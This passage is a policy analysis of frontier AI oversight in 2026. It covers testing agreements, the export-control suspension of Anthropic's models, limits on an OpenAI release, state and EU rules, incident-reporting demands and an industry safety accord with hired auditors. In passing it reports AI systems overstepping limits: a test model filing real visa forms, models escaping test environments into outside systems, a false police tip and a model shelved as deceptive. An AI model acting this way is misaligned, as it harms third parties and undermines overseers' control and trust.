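Britain's AISI names the models it tests, including those of companies that cooperate with it. Its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations was unwelcome to OpenAI, but AISI published it anyway, so the company probably cannot simply veto a finding. In July 2026 AISI also published hacking results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with some results from internal tests it had run in 2025. It had apparently left those older results unpublished for at least six months.

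The New York Times reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It is less clear who decides what to hold back, and whether a company can delay or edit a report before it comes out. Google DeepMind presumably has a say in the text of the joint reports it has agreed to write with the institute.

Some findings reach the public through the developers instead. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from the American center. Such documents are useful, but the company chooses what goes into them. The American center may have found nothing, the companies may have left out what it found, or the center may have asked them not to mention its work.

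### Independent from whom

The halt to American reports does not look like industry capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Losing that public information may well have been against the public interest, but there is no sign that the companies sought it, and OpenAI was asking for a stronger center at the time. Burns's removal is an even clearer example of political control without capture, because it reflected hostility toward a developer. A rule against hiring anyone from the companies would at least have applied to OpenAI's former staff too.

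Conversely, even if Congress gave the center a guaranteed budget and a director whom the president could not dismiss at will, its staff would still depend on developers for models, information and perhaps their next jobs.

The two problems can also combine. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. If that is right, companies can influence the testing center by persuading the White House, without pressuring its testers. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both spoke to Trump shortly before he dropped the May draft of his order. This kind of influence becomes easier the more directly the center reports to the White House, and strict rules on its employees' shares and future jobs would not prevent it.

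The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's existing role into law, which Transformer expected to insulate it somewhat from political influence and help it attract staff. That would make the center harder to abolish, but might not protect its ability to publish. For that, the law would also need to require the center to publish its results by a deadline, perhaps with dangerous details in a separate, secret annex, and to explain any omission to Congress.

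On this report's scale, both agencies score 1 for who directs the checker. They choose their own tests, but the company decides which models to supply and can end the work. For who learns the result, UK AISI seems to score 2 for most of its reports and 1 for those it writes with a company. The American center would also score 2, because the results go to a public body and the White House, not a developer, restricted publication. That score is too generous as a measure of whether the public learns anything, so it needs a note that the White House can withhold the findings.

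## Who decides on release, and what refusal costs

Testing makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. As far as the published descriptions show, neither the American nor the British testing agreements let the agency stop a release, so the decision formally belongs to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to hold back a model in 2026. The US government also took two of Anthropic's models off the market and slowed the release of one of OpenAI's, but it used export law and direct requests, not the testing agreements.

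### Models the companies held back

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, it also chose who could use the model. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that both companies had decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models until that summer.

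In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

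These decisions count somewhat against Ayres and Braithwaite's expectation that companies would ignore safety recommendations that cost them money. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so commercial reasons may also explain holding one back. Mythos Preview is probably the better example, since many customers would have paid for a model that good at hacking. In both cases, though, the company wrote the standard, ran the tests that mattered and judged the result. A developer with lower standards could have released the same model. Nobody outside the companies can count the models they released despite a worrying result, so two known cases of restraint are weak evidence of how often companies show it.

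### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards against hacking, and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

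The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the company refused and that the order was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

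In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, known faults that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

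The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic listed it and UK AISI among the testers, who together spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These tests did not delay the launch. A private company's demonstration, delivered outside the testing agreements, led to the recall within days. This fits Transformer's account that the testing center had little influence on the decision, and it suggests that the agreements are a poor way to decide what is safe to release.

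Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department had first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Anthropic could still call its cooperation voluntary, but it now risked a specific penalty if it stopped.

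### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. Yet it covered foreigners of every nationality and did not specify which military use the models made possible.

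American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service the export rules do not cover, and has said potential access to technology is not a release.

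Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay argued that this reply is unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

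Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend legally, but it would have applied only to some of Anthropic's employees, because ordinary users don't have access to the weights. The government might also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled information, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

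A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic complied without waiting for a ruling. A frontier model may have a newer competitor within months, so a developer can win a lawsuit and still lose most of the model's value. An agency can therefore have considerable power over a release even when its legal authority is doubtful.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only a limited release at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

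OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026).

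Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the limits voluntary and contrasted its position with Anthropic's. But OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. The Decoder took the episode as a sign of how voluntary the government's review really was. Lutnick called Altman even after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials.

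OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. The Commerce Department's testing center ran the review, and Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks. Without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether they made the model safer. Of the releases described here, this is the closest a testing agency came to holding one up, although cabinet members were also involved and OpenAI could apparently have refused without breaking any law.

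The following week, a White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources said that the administration was now dictating who got access to the latest models. One source expected that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future limited rollouts, through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Both accounts could be true if the official was describing the law and the sources were describing what happens in practice. Trump's June order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI had just seen the government switch off a competitor's best models.

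In both countries, the testing agreements score 0 on the six-question scale for who decides what happens after testing. The American government as a whole scored at least 1 in the summer of 2026, because it delayed one release and attached conditions to another, while the British government did nothing comparable. The American score would have been 2 if the courts had confirmed the government's reading of export law.

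### Why companies accept voluntary terms

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may pass a law that imposes costs on it anyway. A company that cares only about its expected costs accepts the agreement if

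cost of the agreement ≤ probability of a law × cost under the law.

Suppose the probability that refusal leads to a law is 0.3, and the law would cost the company 100. Refusing has an expected cost of 30, so the company will accept any agreement that costs it up to 30. An agreement that costs 25 saves it 5 on average. If an election or a change of mood in Congress reduces the probability to 0.1, the limit drops to 10. A company that has to renew its participation with every new model would then be better off leaving the agreement, even though the danger is the same.

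The threat of the law sets the most that the company will agree to spend, but the regulator may accept less. Suppose the law would cost the company 100 and bring the public benefits worth 200, for a net gain of 100. If the law has a 0.3 probability of passing, that chance is worth 30 to a regulator who counts both costs and benefits, and the company's expected cost is also 30. Suppose also that the company, free to choose its own methods, could deliver the same benefits for 80. Every unit it spends then produces benefits of 2.5, or a net gain of 1.5. The regulator should accept any agreement under which the company spends at least 20, since 20 × 1.5 is 30, and the company will accept any that costs it no more than 30.

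The company and the regulator settle somewhere between 20 and 30, depending on who bargains better. If the company spends 30, the public gets benefits of 75. If it spends 20, the public gets only 50, less than the 60 it could have expected from waiting for a law with a 30 percent chance of passing. The regulator still finds the cheaper agreement acceptable because it saves the company money. Segerson and Miceli found that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on factors including bargaining power and the strength of the threat of legislation.

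The model explains part of what happened in AI. The order against Fable showed that a developer that refused could lose its best product for weeks, and it made every other developer consider such an order more likely. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted terms it disliked. The threat was an export control order of uncertain legality rather than a new statute. Developers weigh both kinds of threat the same way, but officials can use an order against one company and spare another. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

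The model leaves out other reasons to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the testing center in 2025, when Lutnick was promising fewer limits and a federal law looked unlikely. The tests found flaws in their products and required little of them. The companies may also have wanted a good relationship with a government that buys their services. Some companies may therefore keep cooperating after the threat fades, most likely those that find the terms easy to meet.

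### Government contracts

A government can also penalize a company for refusing its terms by no longer buying from it. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In June Anthropic was still fighting in court against the designation, which Rozenshtein called legally dubious. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and took it as confirmation that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

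This is a documented case of the government using its business with a frontier developer to put pressure on it. But the government punished Anthropic for insisting on stricter limits on how the military used its models, not for refusing safety tests. An official could use the same tool to make a developer submit to tests. But a company that knows the tool can be used in either kind of dispute can't be sure which refusals will be punished, so the threat is less useful for enforcing any particular safety standard.

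Anthropic had further reasons to avoid a fight. Bove pointed out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework.

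This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no California official has to approve the framework. A company that sets itself a low standard and meets it has complied. The attorney general can enforce a careful developer's commitments more easily than he can get a careless developer to strengthen its own, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks.

Schuett and colleagues argued that high-level requirements adapt better to new risks than detailed rules do but cost more to enforce, so they urged governments to build up expertise quickly. A state prosecutor will need a lot of that expertise to decide whether a developer's evaluation of biological risks matched its published promise.

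New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law uses the same revenue threshold, requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest any of these laws came to public control over release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's.

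Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but developers release models much more often than once a year.

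All three laws score 2 on the scale for the consequences of refusal, because they make it a legal offense, but 0 for who decides on release. The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the duties begin, and 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. A developer that thought only about fines might well pay one to avoid a month's delay. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably deter developers more than the fines do, because a proven violation would help anyone who sued over an accident.

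The state laws also give developers a reason to support a weaker federal scheme. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them by statute. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, either step would give developers less to lose by staying out of a voluntary agreement.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws under which a public body can order a general-purpose model off the market. Its duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

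The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after several rounds of comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable and explains them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company also gives the office a report on each new model around the time of release. This is co-regulation in the EU's sense, because the legislature set the aims, the industry helped with the details and a public authority can enforce the result.

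Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same duties under the Act, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. Refusing to sign therefore has milder consequences than breaking the Act, and companies can sign without believing the code is the best possible set of rules.

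The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

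The Act still does not require approval before release. A developer can put a model on the European market without waiting for the AI Office, and millions of people may be using it by the time the Office objects. The law scores 2 on each of the last two questions because of the Commission's powers, but the Commission has had them for only four months. Whether it would risk a trade dispute by withdrawing a popular American model is a political question that the Act cannot settle.

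### The "not optional" reporting demand

The American federal government made its most forceful demand of AI companies after several accidents at Anthropic. In one, a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it. It submitted one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August, all incomplete, and the department processed none of them. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered this in late September and in early October told the police, who criticized the delay.

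On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House task force on AI, responded with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm and take steps to prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the developers.

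The statement cites no statute, does not define an incident, sets no deadline in days and names no penalty. The leaders who issued it warned only that delay and inadequate repairs would "not be tolerated". They pointed to the memorandum of understanding that Trump had secured from frontier developers, the September 2026 accord, as the basis for the companies' obligations. That accord is voluntary and cannot bind a company that never signed it, but the demand covers all the companies, including any that never signed.

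Officials have some powers they could try to use. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might bring a case against a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. Lutnick could reimpose export controls on Anthropic, which had agreed in June to report malicious activity, although a model that fills in the wrong form by mistake is not obviously malicious. The government could also cancel contracts. None of these powers amounts to a general duty to report, and the SI Force did not invoke any of them.

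California law penalizes developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, but its definition covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Twenty incomplete visa applications would probably not qualify. If they had, the timing might have been lawful under California's 15-day deadline but unlawful under the 72-hour deadline in New York's coming rule, because Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

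About a week after the statement, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on the same subject, which they described as voluntary. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody instructed. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It excludes cases where an attacker tricked the model, because the attacker is then the main cause. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the cause of a failure before restarting a system.

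These definitions are more useful than the October demand because a company can tell from them what it should report. They also show why companies might withhold information without some legal protection. As Hoefer pointed out, a candid report shows regulators and plaintiffs what a company knew and when. Reporting everything may therefore give a company's opponents evidence for a lawsuit, and there is no stated federal penalty for keeping quiet. Congress could change these incentives by fining companies that don't report and limiting how courts may use prompt reports.

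For now, the demand scores 1 for the consequences of refusal, because after June companies have reason to take the threat behind it seriously. It would score 2 if a statute or valid regulation set a penalty for refusing. The statement's firm wording does not affect the score.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

Anthropic obeyed the order against Fable while arguing that the government should have a better version of the same power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the order, Anthropic likewise asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

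Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went beyond the release of models to their training. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His reason for moving the decision earlier makes sense if the danger arises inside the company, where a model can cause harm or speed up the building of its successor before anyone decides whether to release it.

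Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a leading company would benefit if rules slowed the companies behind it. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and Sacks could reasonably distrust a rule that so many of the companies it would regulate seemed to want.

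But the proposal would give officials a strong power over Anthropic, and this administration had already used a weaker one against the company. The waiting period would also apply first to whoever had the strongest model. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would have to show that the law would serve the industry at the public's expense. Whether it would depends on details such as whether it exempts small developers and who judges the risk of a training run.

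Sacks had a stronger objection in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. A law that blocked training in the United States would not stop it in China, so the law's benefits depend partly on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether their government would agree to similar limits. But some of the risks Amodei wants to prevent would come from American companies' own models, and a competitor's recklessness would not reduce those risks.

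Sacks could cite the Fable case as evidence that the government can already act quickly when it has to, without a new licensing system. Amodei could answer that officials acted on disputed evidence, gave no detailed reasons, and left the company to negotiate its way back onto the market. A statute would improve on this only if it made officials publish their standard and give a developer a prompt chance to contest the decision. Without those limits, if Congress granted the power to block training, a future administration could treat a developer it disliked much as this one treated Anthropic in June, with far less legal doubt.

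## Promises made to governments, and auditors hired by the companies

Congress has passed nothing like Amodei's proposal. Instead, six companies promised in a September 2026 accord with the White House to tighten control of their models and hire outsiders to check how well the controls work. Government staff examine the models under the testing agreements, but the accord gives them no part in checking the controls. AI companies have made similar promises to governments since 2023, so there is some evidence of what they do after signing.

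### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

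The White House presented the document as "an important first step" toward law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023). The companies intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether 16 companies had kept their commitments, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

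On average, the companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's technical reports help companies keep such commitments, but companies that already take safety seriously are probably also more likely to join.

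The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that doesn't fit the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two with nonzero scores can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of 48. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for offering rewards for reporting flaws. Half the companies scored zero on this, although a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them.

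Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, both through their 2024 memoranda with the American testing institute. The other 14 companies had made the same general promise, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had kept it. The promise seems to have had visible results only where a specific agency had an agreement to receive the information.

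These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The scoring was also generous in places. The average for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that generate them, so they met the commitment automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

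The vague wording of the commitments made them hard to score. The two scorers initially agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed at random. Almost any company can claim to "advance privacy", and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

MIT Technology Review had made a simpler check in 2024 by asking the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, labeling and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting publicly and helping outsiders report flaws. Its results broadly agree with those of Wang and colleagues, but both checks relied on the companies' own accounts, and neither could show what the companies would have done without the promises.

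### The 2024 Seoul commitments

Companies made a more demanding set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. Twenty companies eventually signed, each agreeing to set its own thresholds at which the risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

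The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining all this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Publishing a framework is probably the easiest Seoul promise to keep and certainly the easiest to check, so the 40 percent failure rate is discouraging.

The count covers only whether a framework exists, so it would include a company whose thresholds no model will ever reach. The promise to stop is harder to test, because outsiders can see whether a company keeps it only if the company builds a model that exceeds its own threshold and says so. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly close to such a case.

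### The September 2026 accord

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. One of OpenAI's accidents involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

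President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control:

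- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company makes repairs

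The layers protect against different failures. A team of employees can find a danger without anyone acting on it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face hack. A board committee that heard those concerns directly might have insisted on a response, if its members had understood them.

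Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If so, the companies wrote at least the core of the document, even if officials later changed parts of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will probably write most of the detail too.

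Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a moral obligation doesn't allow anyone to sue or any official to impose a fine. He expected other pressures to work instead, arguing that the executives' "companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that they would be "policing each other". Rivals have some reason to watch one another, since one company's accident could bring new laws on all of them. But they also share an interest in keeping accidents quiet, and a company that exposes a competitor risks being exposed in return.

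Ten days after the signing, the White House task force cited the accord as the basis for its demand that companies report incidents. The signatories also left open the possibility of writing the four steps into law, as the Biden White House had done with its "first step" in 2023. Congress passed no such law in the three years between the two documents, so the remark is probably not a reliable sign that one is coming.

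### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the SI Force met the six companies, and the White House announced five dates. The table follows the lists in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) and The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company should do | What remains open |
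|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What powers the team will have |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting controls in place, with roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
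| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether anyone else will learn what it concludes |

The last item is less firm than the others, because the White House said the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

The order of the dates is odd. A company that hires its auditor on the last day of December has another month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then meet on the day those standards take effect, before the auditor has finished anything. At that first meeting, the committee could confirm that the company had hired people and written documents, but it could hardly tell whether the controls work.

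The deadlines still have some value. On 1 January, outsiders will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is, which gives them more to go on than the 2023 commitments did. A company that misses the date faces no stated penalty, but it would have to explain itself to a White House that has already taken one developer's models off the market. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the SI Force also started work in October with "a 120-day clock", so officials have a reason to want results by early 2027.

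The companies may answer those officials as a group. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the task force and the signatories will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. That would save some time, but it could also make it harder for officials to see that one company lags behind the rest, because an association normally speaks for its members and avoids ranking them.

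### Who the auditor works for

The AI Now Institute calls audits by a company's own teams "first-party" and audits by vendors the company hires, such as Deloitte or PwC, "second-party." By these definitions, the accord provides for one audit of each kind. It does not provide for audits by people who have no contract with the company, such as university researchers or journalists.

Hired auditors can still be honest. They depend on their reputation, and a firm that approved a model shortly before a disaster would lose clients. But they have more reason to fear losing a client than auditors in most markets do. Thousands of American companies need a financial auditor, whereas the accord has six signatories. A firm that loses one signatory as a client loses a sixth of the market, and the other five will learn the reason.

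The company also has considerable control over what its auditor examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. She described a firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests only within it and issues a favorable report. Customers who don't know what the firm left out may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

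A second problem is that the audits, as described, take the company's own intentions as the standard. Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) said they would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Suppose a developer decides that its filter should block 90 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon. An auditor finds that it blocks 93 percent and reports that the control works. Nobody in this process has asked whether letting 7 percent through is acceptable, even though a determined attacker can try many times and may need only one success.

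The report then goes to the board committee. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines require anyone to publish the report or give it to the government. The committee must see that the company fixes what the auditor found, but its members owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Duggan (2026) advised directors to take a more active part in overseeing AI, though whether they do is largely up to them.

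An unfavorable audit report could still matter in court. Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though they rarely win. A report that a committee read and set aside would be useful evidence for them, and it might also help people harmed by a model. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball. These risks give a board reason to act on a report, but they also give managers a reason to choose an auditor who writes little down.

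### Financial auditing before and after 2002

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares audits of algorithms with the financial audits that changed how businesses worked in the 20th century. (Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a product look safe or fair.) The comparison is useful partly because financial auditing failed badly at the end of that century, when auditors were in a position much like the one the accord creates.

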